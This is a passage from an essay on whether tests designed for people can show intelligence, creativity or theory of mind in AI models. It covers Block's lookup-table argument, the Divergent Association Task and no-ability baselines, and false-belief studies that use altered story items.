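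In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks how a system that exceeds human performance in advanced mathematics can sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or confidently summarise a book that does not exist. People who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, and examiners rely on this when they generalise from a few questions. Mitchell argues that AI systems' abilities are too uneven for the same generalisation. Examiners also assume that human candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet.

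This holds machines to the same standard as people. If someone won a mathematics olympiad and then repeatedly failed at simple arithmetic, we would also be puzzled, and we might check how they had won.

Mitchell also describes a neural network that was very accurate at classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant. Researchers found that it had partly relied on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions.

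How far her argument applies to a given model depends on how uneven that model's abilities are. Her examples come mostly from 2025 and earlier, so they don't establish how uneven later models are. People's abilities may be uneven too, given their mistakes about 798 and the soup on the table, so we would need to give people the same questions before calling a model's failure unhumanlike.

### What produces the performance

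Even if a model matched people on every question, the philosopher Edward Feser would not take that as proof of intelligence. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he compares the definition used by Chen and colleagues to defining gold as a yellowish metal. A miner could not use that definition to prove he had found gold, because pyrite meets it too. Similarly, a list of things that intelligent beings can do will not distinguish intelligence from a good simulation of it.

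Feser goes further and says we already know which of the two AI is. We know a stage magician's act is not real magic, however impressive it is, because it relies on sleight of hand and illusion. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meanings, so better training only makes the simulation more convincing. He regards this as a conceptual point about the methods, which no test result could confirm or refute.

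The comparison with gold is sound and shows a gap in the argument from performance. The comparison with magic requires more assumptions. Neurons also respond to physical properties of their inputs, so Feser needs to explain why brains can grasp meanings and computers cannot. He refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls* for a fuller account. Commenters ask which tasks he thinks a machine without intelligence will never be able to do, and he names none in the post.

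Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, makes a related objection without ruling out machine intelligence in principle. He argues that our concept of intelligence comes from human beings, and that we do not fully understand how the human mind produces its behaviour. We do know that language models work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens (words or pieces of words), and he argues that this explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. In his view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

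But developers can know what they trained a model to do without knowing how it does it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The consistency argument also counts against Vannacci's standard, because people would no longer meet that standard if neuroscientists ever explained all human behaviour by the workings of the brain.

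The philosopher Tim Maudlin offers a more modest version on Daily Nous. A quick look is normally enough to tell that fruit in a shop is real. If he knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing imitations, and that he might be looking at one, he would need to look more closely. Similarly, knowing that an answer came from an unaided human is evidence about how to interpret it, so asking more of a machine is not necessarily a bias.

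Maudlin's reasoning fits the earlier arithmetic, in which passes were trustworthy only because imitators were rare. It justifies asking for more evidence before crediting a machine with an ability, which the consistency argument allows, but it doesn't justify treating failure on the harder test as proof that the ability is missing.

### A machine that only looks things up

Block devised the standard example of perfect performance without intelligence. Suppose a test consists of an hour of typed conversation. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say.

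When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can reply sensibly to anything in this way for the full hour. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of all its clever remarks beforehand.

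The same method works for a test of any fixed length, so no finite set of answers can logically rule out a lookup table. Block concludes that the capacity to behave intelligently is not sufficient for intelligence and that how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. On his figures, only the judge's 50 sentences would then vary, which leaves (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, still far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

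Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned this reply into a calculation based on the laws of physics. According to his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a memorizing machine could sustain a conversation for a few seconds at most. Anything in our universe that converses sensibly for an hour is therefore doing more than looking up whole conversations.

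Block's main answer is that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He is right about that, and Shieber's calculation doesn't refute it. But people who give tests usually want evidence about an actual test-taker, so it matters a great deal to them whether an imitator could physically exist.

The physical limit rules out storing replies for every open conversation, but not storing the answers to a fixed examination. The answer key to 40 questions with four options each takes 80 bits, about as much as ten typed letters. An imitator also need not store every answer. The word-picking procedure that beats people on the Divergent Association Task stores none. Block expects that a machine built to do only as well as most people could combine a smaller table with conversational tricks, since people get bored, misread sentences and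 ramble.

### What people's failures leave open

Block also used the consistency argument. One way to make his machine fail is to require success in conversations of any length, because a table only covers conversations up to some length. He answers that few people could pass a test lasting ninety years and nobody could pass one lasting five hundred, so the requirement cannot be necessary for intelligence. Another proposal is to require methods that don't need explosively more computing power as a task gets longer. Block replies that human thinking may not meet that condition.

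He could hold both that some tests are too strict for people and that passing a test proves too little about machines, because the two claims concern different columns of the two-by-two table. The consistency argument uses only the column for those who have the ability, counting how many of them fail. Data on able people cannot show how many imitators pass.

Suppose a test of creativity fails 80% of creative people, and its designers lower the pass mark until most of them pass. If a language model now passes too, fairness does not require the designers to call it creative. They have established only that its earlier failure did not show a lack of creativity. The lower mark may also let more imitators pass.

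The reverse mistake is to treat every pass by a machine as imitation because the machine works differently from us. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) criticises both inferring humanlike understanding from broad performance and inferring a complete lack of understanding from next-word prediction. Block's own position does not support the second inference. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent.

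The particular way the lookup machine works disqualifies it. Block compares it to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and copies each one's moves in his game with the other. Jones must either beat one of them or draw with both, even if he knows nothing about chess strategy. An observer could expose him by watching where he got his moves or by making him play a single opponent, but not from the results alone.

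## Creativity tests and procedures with no creativity

Nobody could build Block's lookup machine for an hour of open conversation, but some creativity tests are so narrow that a few lines of code can outscore most people. Researchers check these tests by scoring a *no-ability baseline*, a procedure that plainly lacks the ability being tested.

If a baseline procedure with no creativity passes the test, the result is a false positive, and we can recognize this without settling hard questions about the test-taker's mind. This finding remains valid when better models appear, though it doesn't show how any other test-taker passed. If the baseline fails, that doesn't show the test is sound, since a cleverer procedure might pass.

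### How the Divergent Association Task works

Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, introduced the task as a quick measure of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. They reasoned that creative people can more easily think of remote ideas or hold back obvious ones. Participants must avoid proper names and technical terms, and most finish in about a minute and a half. Only the first seven valid words out of ten count, so a list with one or two misspellings can still be scored.

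A program called GloVe represents each word as a long list of numbers, which depend on the words that appear near it across billions of web pages. The *cosine similarity* of two words is close to 1 if they turn up in much the same contexts and close to 0 if their contexts are unrelated. The score is

100 × the mean of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of words.

Suppose someone names three words, and the similarities of the three pairs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their mean is 0.8, and the score is 80. With seven words there are 21 pairs to average.

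People usually score between 65 and 90. One participant named arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg and body, and scored about 50. The words bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes and tree got an average score of 78. The words hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato and violin scored 95, which Olson and colleagues call very high.

The formula doesn't account for whether the words are appropriate to any context, so the task leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people can change their scores by deliberately choosing rare words or words that rhyme.

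### A pass mark that would stop the procedure

The word-picking procedure that Schapiro and colleagues tested draws on about 42,000 English nouns. Its average of 94.1 comes from 120 runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The human average of 78.4 has a standard deviation of 6.4, and the answers of 55 language models averaged 81.1 (3.0). If all three sets of scores follow bell curves, different pass marks would have these results:

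| Pass mark | People who pass | Models' answers that pass | Runs of the procedure that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 91% | over 99% | practically all |
| 80 | 40% | 64% | practically all |
| 90 | 3.5% | under 1% | practically all |
| 95.6 | 0.4% | practically none | 5% |

A mark of 95.6, high enough to turn away 95% of the procedure's runs, would also turn away about 996 of every 1,000 people.

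The human figures may be a little low. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) used the scores of 100,000 people who had done the task on its official website. A score of 85.6 was higher than 72% of those scores, but it would be higher than 87% on the bell curve behind the table. If the website scores have the same spread as that curve but a higher average, about 16 people in 1,000 would reach 95.6. Even if only one person in ten is creative, and everyone who passes is one of them, at least 84% of creative people would fail.

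A defender of the task could object that the procedure has an unfair advantage, because it chooses words by the same kind of distance that the score measures and so has something like the answer key. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues point out that language models have no direct access to those distances. The objection is fair as far as the models are concerned, but it does not apply to a baseline that knows nothing about the scoring.

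### Random nouns from a dictionary

Nakajima and colleagues tested one such baseline, random nouns. They drew ten nouns at a time from a dictionary called WordNet, 500 times, and compared the results with those of 15 models. No model family beat the random nouns at any *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.

They scored the words with a different program, Sentence-BERT, because GloVe tends to exaggerate the distances between rare words. This reduced the problem, but rare words may still explain part of the result. The random nouns came from a dictionary, which is full of obscure words, while the models were instructed not to use specialised vocabulary. Random draws from a list of everyday nouns would have been a fairer baseline. The newest of the 15 models date from 2025, so the experiment also doesn't show whether current models would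 beat the random nouns.

Nakajima and colleagues describe another baseline as non-creative. They told the same models to maximise their score on the Divergent Association Task, naming the test, and most model families scored higher than with the ordinary instructions. This shows that knowing what the test rewards helps. But whether language models are creative is in dispute, so their scores cannot prove that the test passes something uncreative, as the random nouns' scores can.

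Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked several models to "make a list of 10 words" with no mention of differences, and every model scored lower than it did with the real instructions. This is good evidence, as they argued, that the models were following the task's instructions and not simply producing random words. But following the instructions well requires no creativity, as the word-picking procedure shows.

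### Adding a cue word

Nakajima and colleagues tried to repair the task with a conditional version, the Conditional Divergent Association Task, in which the ten nouns must differ from each other but also relate to a cue word. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included fragmentation, harmony and coalition.

The *novelty* score uses the original formula. The *appropriateness* score is

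100 × the mean of (1 + cosine similarity with the cue) over the words.

Three words with similarities to the cue of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would score 140 for appropriateness. A model's final score is its average novelty, but this counts only if the model's answers are significantly more appropriate than random nouns. Small, fast models generally scored higher for creativity than large ones, whose words were closer to the cue and less varied.

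The appropriateness requirement is easy to meet. All 15 models met it at every temperature, so it did not affect their ranking. When Schapiro and colleagues ran the task on more models, at least one, Qwen3 14B, failed it at every temperature, so the requirement can exclude some poor answers.

A procedure with no creativity could probably meet it too. Suppose it answers each cue with one closely associated word and six random nouns. If the associated word's similarity to the cue is 0.7 and the random nouns average 0.1, the list scores about 119 for appropriateness, against 110 for random nouns alone. Over the 539 cues that Nakajima and colleagues used, this difference would almost certainly be statistically significant, so the procedure would pass, with novelty about as high as that of random nouns.

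Using the same measure of similarity for both scores also creates a trade-off between them. If every word has a similarity of *a* to the cue and the words have nothing else in common, any two of them have a similarity of *a*². Increasing *a* from 0.1 to 0.5 then raises appropriateness from 110 to 150 but lowers novelty from 99 to 75. Some of the gap between large and small models may come from this trade-off rather than from a difference in creativity.

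The human comparison uses only 99 usable answers, written in English by eleven people from the researchers' lab and personal networks, nine of them native Dutch speakers. When two participants answered the same cue, their novelty scores agreed no better than chance.

The scores don't seem to predict much in models either. Schapiro and colleagues compared the scores with seven benchmarks of creative work and found no significant correlation with any. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72.7 on the conditional task and GPT-5.4 scored 68.6, which would be surprising if the task measured general creative ability.

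### The same words again and again

People normally take the Divergent Association Task once, so nobody finds out whether they would give the same answer next time. Schapiro and colleagues gave it to each model 40 times at each temperature. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score of all 55 models and used "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Raising the temperature made no real difference.

The table shows how varied some of the answers were at the ordinary temperature. Forty answers contain 400 words in all.

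| Model | Average score | Different words in 40 answers | Most repeated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 | 98 | quasar (39 answers) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6 | 131 | justice (40) |
| Command R+ | 87.7 | 351 | galaxy (7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 84.0 | 13 | basket (40) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before tuning | 82.0 | 341 | food (3) |

(The scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Command R+ are averages over three temperatures.)

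The tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, scored above the human average using a stock of 13 words, which is about what we would expect from a memorised list. Command R+ also scored well but hardly repeated itself, so a memorised list cannot explain every high score.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to cause some of the repetition. Schapiro and colleagues tested five models before and after tuning. The average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words fell from 296 to 97.

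People's word lists look far more varied than a model's. In the data from Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, the most common human word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists, while "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's. But this compares 100,000 different people with one model that starts afresh each time. A person who forgot each attempt before making the next might repeat words too. Schapiro and colleagues also mention the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's point that a person with a few fixed associations can still be creative if those associations differ from everyone else's.

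Repetition matters in practice, even if it is weak evidence about any single answer. A writer who asks a model for a plot may be pleased with the result until they learn that thousands of other writers got much the same one. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026) notes that individual outputs may seem creative although the models' output as a whole is very uniform.

Schapiro and colleagues compared scores on the Divergent Association Task with two benchmarks that give a model the same open-ended request repeatedly and measure how much its answers differ. Neither benchmark correlated significantly with the task, which suggests that producing one list of unrelated words and producing a different answer each time are separate abilities in these models.

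### What the task predicts in models

The same study provides the best evidence in the task's favour. Schapiro and colleagues correlated scores on the task with all seven benchmarks, then repeated this after removing the part of each benchmark score predictable from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Benchmark | Correlation | After allowing for general capability |
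|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (Chatbot Arena) | 0.49* | 0.39* |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench) | 0.76* | 0.53* |
| Creative writing (Mazur) | 0.61* | 0.68* |
| Variety of answers (Hivemind) | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Variety of answers (NoveltyBench) | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Combining unrelated concepts (Kombine) | 0.69* | 0.32 |
| Scientific ideas (LiveIdeaBench) | 0.23 | 0.20 |

No other test they tried correlated significantly with all three writing benchmarks after the correction for general capability. In the Remote Associates Test, for instance, the model has to give a word that links three others, such as "cheese" for cottage, swiss and cake. Its correlations with the writing benchmarks fell from between 0.44 and 0.62 to between 0.08 and 0.28 after the correction, so a model's score on it mostly reflects how capable the model is overall.

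The test that a word-picking procedure can beat is also the best predictor of creative writing. A test can be easy to game and still be informative about test-takers that don't game it, just as arithmetic tests are useful despite calculators. The procedure cannot write a story at all, but among models that can, those that name more distant nouns tend to write better stories.

Schapiro and colleagues also cite earlier work that located the parts of a model that matter for divergent thinking and strengthened them. This raised the model's scores on the divergent thinking task and people's ratings of the creativity of its longer work. If that result holds, at least some models may use some of the same parts for both.

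There are reasons for caution about the correlations. The Arena rankings come from people's preferences between pairs of answers, but language models judged the other two writing benchmarks. The corrected results also depend on how the words are scored. The table averages scores from three programs, and with GloVe alone, the original method, only the Mazur correlation stays significant. The finding on scientific ideas is weak evidence in the other direction, because with so few models the researchers could have detected only a correlation of about 0.56 or more.

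The correlations also come only from comparisons between models. They are evidence that the task can be used to guess which of two models writes better fiction, but not that a model with a score of 85 is more creative than a person with a score of 78.

### Creative people with low scores

Olson and colleagues justified the task partly by its correlation with the older Alternative Uses Task, in which people think of uses for a common object. For a brick, building a house is a typical answer, and *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026) gives a paperweight as a more creative one.

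In Olson and colleagues' version, participants had two minutes to list uses for each of five objects. Raters scored fluency (the number of uses), flexibility (the number of different kinds of use) and originality (how rare each answer was among the participants). Tying up hair with a rubber band earned no originality points because over 10% of people suggested it. Using it as string earned one point, as a tourniquet two, and as dental floss three. An answer's originality score therefore depends on who else takes the test and when. For example, changing the card in a smartphone was a rare use for a paper clip a decade earlier, but had become one of the most common.

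The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a broader, standardised set of exercises, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event or completing an unfinished drawing. Trained raters score the responses.

In Olson and colleagues' two full student samples, scores on the Divergent Association Task correlated at 0.32 to 0.35 with flexibility and originality on the Alternative Uses Task. The correlations were about 0.5 among 57 students who raters judged had followed the instructions and used no special strategy. They were 0.13 in a larger study with a shortened Alternative Uses Task.

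The next link, from tests to creative work in life, is weaker. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool many studies, for correlations of about 0.17 and 0.22 between Alternative Uses scores and the creative achievements people report. The 0.17 figure comes from *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement* (Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues), which covers divergent-thinking tests more generally.

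A correlation of 0.2 means that differences in test scores account for 4% of the differences in achievement. If scores and achievements both follow bell curves, about 36% of the most accomplished tenth of people would score below average. If only the top tenth of scorers passed, about 83% of this accomplished group would fail, compared with 90% if scores were unrelated to achievement.

Many of those failures would be false exclusions, because a record of creative work is good evidence that someone is creative. But we cannot call a high score a false admission just because the person has no achievements, since they may have lacked training, money, time or luck. Self-reports are also imprecise, which makes the measured correlation weaker than the true one.

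We also can't tell from these figures how well the Divergent Association Task predicts achievement. If it correlates at 0.35 with the Alternative Uses Task, and the Alternative Uses Task correlates at 0.2 with achievement, the correlation between the Divergent Association Task and achievement could mathematically be anything from −0.85 to 0.99. It would be 0.07 if the two were connected only through what the Alternative Uses Task measures. Olson and colleagues left real-world achievement for future research.

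The task's creators never proposed it as a criterion for being creative. *Frequently asked questions*, a page on the task's website, says that it measures "only a sliver" of creativity and partly measures verbal ability. The page tells people with low scores that the task misses many kinds of creativity. An inventive cook with a small vocabulary could do badly on it, and so could a composer taking it in a second language.

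### How models compare with people

Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed work up to June 2026 and found that models beat average human performance on divergent-thinking tasks in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. They add that the advantage depends partly on fluency, since models can produce many ideas, and that the best people still outscored the models in large samples.

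Earlier results were more mixed. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists eight comparisons. In one, GPT-3's uses for objects were less original than those of 42 psychology students, but more useful. In another, six chatbots matched 100 people on average, but 9% of the people beat them. In their own experiment, Domanti and colleagues split 81 students into a more creative and a less creative group. GPT-4o's ideas were more original than the less creative group's but less original than the more creative group's.

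Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study that put GPT-4 in the top 1% for originality and fluency on the Torrance tests. A pass mark at that level would fail 99% of people and pass GPT-4. Deciding whether the test would be wrong to pass GPT-4 requires other evidence, because GPT-4, unlike a procedure that picks random nouns, is not known to lack creativity.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025 on the Divergent Association Task. Several models beat the average for all the people, but none beat the average of the top half. GPT-5.4 probably does. It averaged 91.7 in Schapiro and colleagues' study, while the top half of people would average about 84 on Olson and colleagues' figures, or about 87 if the website sample is more typical. But a procedure that cannot be creative scores 94, so a higher score is weak evidence that the model is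 creative.

Familiarity may also inflate the models' results. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard creativity tests are comparatively easy for language models because the questions often appear in their training data. They propose CREATE, a harder test with 931 questions, such as how a racing driver is connected to someone who has been the partner of a particular model. Answers score higher when the connections are true, distinctive and different from each other. The strongest models did better than weaker ones, but none came close to finding all the good connections. The questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so a program that searched it for unusual routes would be an obvious no-ability baseline.

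Writing gives a test-taker more room to show creativity, but automatic scores for it can also reward things other than creativity. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared haikus and film synopses by people with those by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, using a measure of the distance in meaning between the words of a text. The human texts scored higher. But haikus traditionally describe nature, and the human ones strayed further from it. People's haikus may therefore have scored higher because they ignored the brief, much as random nouns score well on the Divergent Association Task. On a measure of how little a text repeats itself, the models' synopses scored higher than the human ones.

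Human judgement of whole stories avoids that problem. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite an evaluation with the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which adapts Torrance's approach for use on fiction. Stories by language models passed its individual tests 3 to 10 times less often than stories by professional writers. This is some evidence that the models of the time lacked abilities that their scores on shorter tests might suggest they had. But most people are not professional writers either, so the comparison doesn't show that the models were less creative than an ordinary person. The evaluation dates from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence of how current ones would do.

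## Theory-of-mind tests and what happens when the questions change

Researchers can score any list of nouns on the Divergent Association Task, so it is easy to check the task with random ones. Questions about a story are harder to answer at random, so researchers who suspect that a model has only learned the usual answers tend to change the story. A test-taker who understands the new story should adjust their answer, while one who learned the usual answer by rote should repeat it. An *altered item* is a question changed in this way, so that someone with the ability should still get it right.

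Many altered items come from tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want, and so predict what they will do. In the best-known test, the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. A child who has watched this has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. In the *unexpected-contents* task, a child finds sweets in a crayon box and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains.

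Both tasks involve a false belief because, if Sally's belief were true, a child could predict her behaviour just by knowing where the chocolate was, without thinking about her mind.

### Why young children fail

Four-year-olds tend to pass the Sally-Anne task and younger children tend to fail it, saying that Sally will look in the box. Many psychologists concluded that children only begin to understand beliefs at about four. Bloom and German disagreed in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000).

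Their first reason is that passing takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, remember two hiding places, and realise that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Two control tasks support this. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs an object and then moves it, and the child has to say where the object is in the photograph. In the screens task, the experimenter puts a marble into a box, then hides the box and a basket beside it behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts a second marble into an identical box, then moves that marble to an identical basket. The child has to say where the marble behind the screen is.

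Three-year-olds fail both tasks, although neither involves anybody's beliefs, so their failure on the Sally-Anne task may have little to do with beliefs either. Older autistic children pass both controls but fail the Sally-Anne task, which does suggest a specific difficulty with false beliefs. (In 2019, Gernsbacher and Yergeau disputed the broader claim that autistic people lack theory of mind.)

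Bloom and German's second reason is that theory of mind involves more than passing tests like the Sally-Anne task. In a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf and later asked a parent to help get it. They were more likely to name the toy and point to the shelf if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there, so they seemed to allow for what the parent knew. Separate evidence like this suggests that a young child's failure on the Sally-Anne task is a false exclusion.

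Bloom and German still thought that success was informative, and that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. That is reasonable for test-takers that have never read about the task, but language models probably have.

### When the belief is true

In the control version of the false-belief task, the character watches the object move and so knows where it is. Three-year-olds usually get this right, perhaps only because they say where the object is. But children begin to fail the control at about the age when they begin to pass the false-belief version, and they often keep failing it until about age ten.

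Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True...*, gave both versions to 88 children aged three to six. Children who did well on one tended to do worse on the other (correlation −0.28). The researchers suspected that the question was confusing because people rarely ask where someone will look when the answer is obvious. A child who knows that beliefs can be false may therefore suspect a trick.

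To check this, they used a coloured sign that shows where a vehicle is. The vehicle moves, the sign changes to match, and the child says which location the sign indicates. This question is just as trivial, but it isn't about anyone's mind. 93% of the children answered it correctly. In earlier experiments, children had no trouble with the true-belief task when the experimenter introduced it as a "baby question".

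Other psychologists take the failures as a sign that children do not fully understand beliefs until much later. If Schidelko and colleagues are right, the control task on its own wrongly passes three-year-olds who just report where the object is and wrongly fails six-year-olds who understand what the character knows.

### How models scored on the human tests

The first comparisons between models and people used these tasks and similar ones. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks in a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, about as many as six-year-old children do.

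*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with about 50 people on each of five tests. In one of them, the hinting test, the test-taker has to work out what someone is indirectly asking for.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Level with people, near perfect | Level with people, near perfect | Level with people, near perfect |
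| Irony | Above people | Below | Below |
| Hinting | Above | No clear difference | Below |
| Strange stories | Above | No clear difference | Below |
| Faux pas | Below | Far below | Above |

Strachan and colleagues also wrote new questions with the same logic as the published ones. GPT-4 did about as well on the new questions, so it had not simply memorised the published text.

The faux pas test errs in both directions. In one story, Lisa calls a friend's newly hung curtains horrible, and the key question is whether she knew they were new. The correct answer to the key question is always no, so a procedure that answered "no" without reading the stories would get full marks. LLaMA2-70B got full marks in all but one run. Follow-up tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know suggested that the model was just inclined to say the speaker didn't know.

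GPT-4 usually lost marks for being cautious. It answered, arguably correctly, that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't, GPT-4 got every question right.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) avoided this weakness by making half of its statements false. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" to every statement and scored 50%. Higher-order theory of mind means keeping track of nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another person believes. In tests run between late 2023 and early 2024, GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on the hardest statements, which contained six mental states.

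The adult score probably overstates how well individual people did. Each person judged one statement, and the researchers counted only the majority's answer for each statement. If every person had a 70% chance of being right, the majority of a group of 50 would be right about 99.8% of the time. A typical adult may therefore have done worse than GPT-4 even where the two scores were equal.

Models have also outscored people on tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to understand and manage emotions. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, including ChatGPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. A pass mark of 70% would fail the average person and pass the average model,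 but the averages don't show whether either result would be wrong.

### Changing the story

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) starts with stories that Kosinski had given to GPT-3.5. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. Ullman then changed the story so that Sam no longer had a good reason to believe that.

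| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes with a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. It gave a 99% probability that Mark would think the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it himself.

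GPT-3.5 did not fail every time. Ullman also had it complete a sentence about what Sam, who is delighted to find the bag, loves eating. When the bag was transparent, the model favoured popcorn, the correct answer, by 58% to 36%, but an accidental extra space in the prompt made it favour chocolate.

Ullman argues that a failure like this should count for more than many successes. If a machine can do a hundred sums like 5 × 5 but completely fails on 213 × 261, we should not give it over 99% for multiplication, because it evidently hasn't learned the general method. But many people who know how to multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. Failing a changed question is good evidence against an ability only if the change hasn't made the question harder in ways unrelated to that ability.

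Kosinski argued that either models that pass these tests have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for children but not for models, because we have reason to think models produce their answers differently. This fits Messick's view that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted.

But Ullman also recommends a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, and says that someone could reasonably still deny that they have it even if they passed the altered questions. That denial would need separate evidence about how the models produce their answers, because without such evidence it amounts to treating every pass as imitation.

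### Which step was missing

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated why models failed the transparent-container story. A reader has to infer that a transparent container reveals its contents, that the character looks at the container when she reads its label, and that she recognises what she sees. The researchers spelled out these steps in different versions of the story and asked the models what the character loves eating. With two possible answers, guessing would score 50%.

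| Wording | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 18% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Telling GPT-4 that the character recognised the contents helped most, and it apparently did not need an explanation of "transparent". A model that only matched the format of the story to a familiar answer should have kept giving that answer, so Pi and colleagues think GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated. They think it may have failed because it didn't infer what the character would see and recognise.

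Whether that excuses the failure depends on what the test is meant to measure. Working out what people know from what they can see is arguably part of theory of mind, and Pi and colleagues agree that a robust theory of mind must include it. They also acknowledge that the word "recognises" may have been a hint, because it refers to the character's mental state.

### Whether people pass the altered questions

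Ullman assumed that changes like these would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving similarly altered stories to 757 people, who also failed half of them, so the changes were not trivial for people. Hu and colleagues note that the models still did significantly worse than the people.

People may have been confused for the same reason as the children in the true-belief task. Ullman's changes remove the character's reason for holding a false belief, but the story still draws attention to a misleading label. Hu and colleagues point out that readers expect a writer to mention things for a reason. They may therefore conclude that the label matters, just as some people may have assumed the stove was relevant to the soup in Studdiford and Lupyan's question.

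Adults also make mistakes on more ordinary versions of these tests. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used answers from 613 people who had each read one passage in which someone moves an object while another character is either present or absent. About 83% of the answers were correct, so many adults would probably fail a test that required a perfect score over several passages.

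A fair comparison therefore has to measure how much each alteration lowers people's scores as well as models'. Suppose people's scores fall from 95% to 60% when the story changes, and a model's fall from 95% to 20%. People lose 35 points and the model loses 75, so only the extra 40 points are evidence of a weakness that people don't share. Some of those 40 may still come from an irrelevant demand that is harder for the model.

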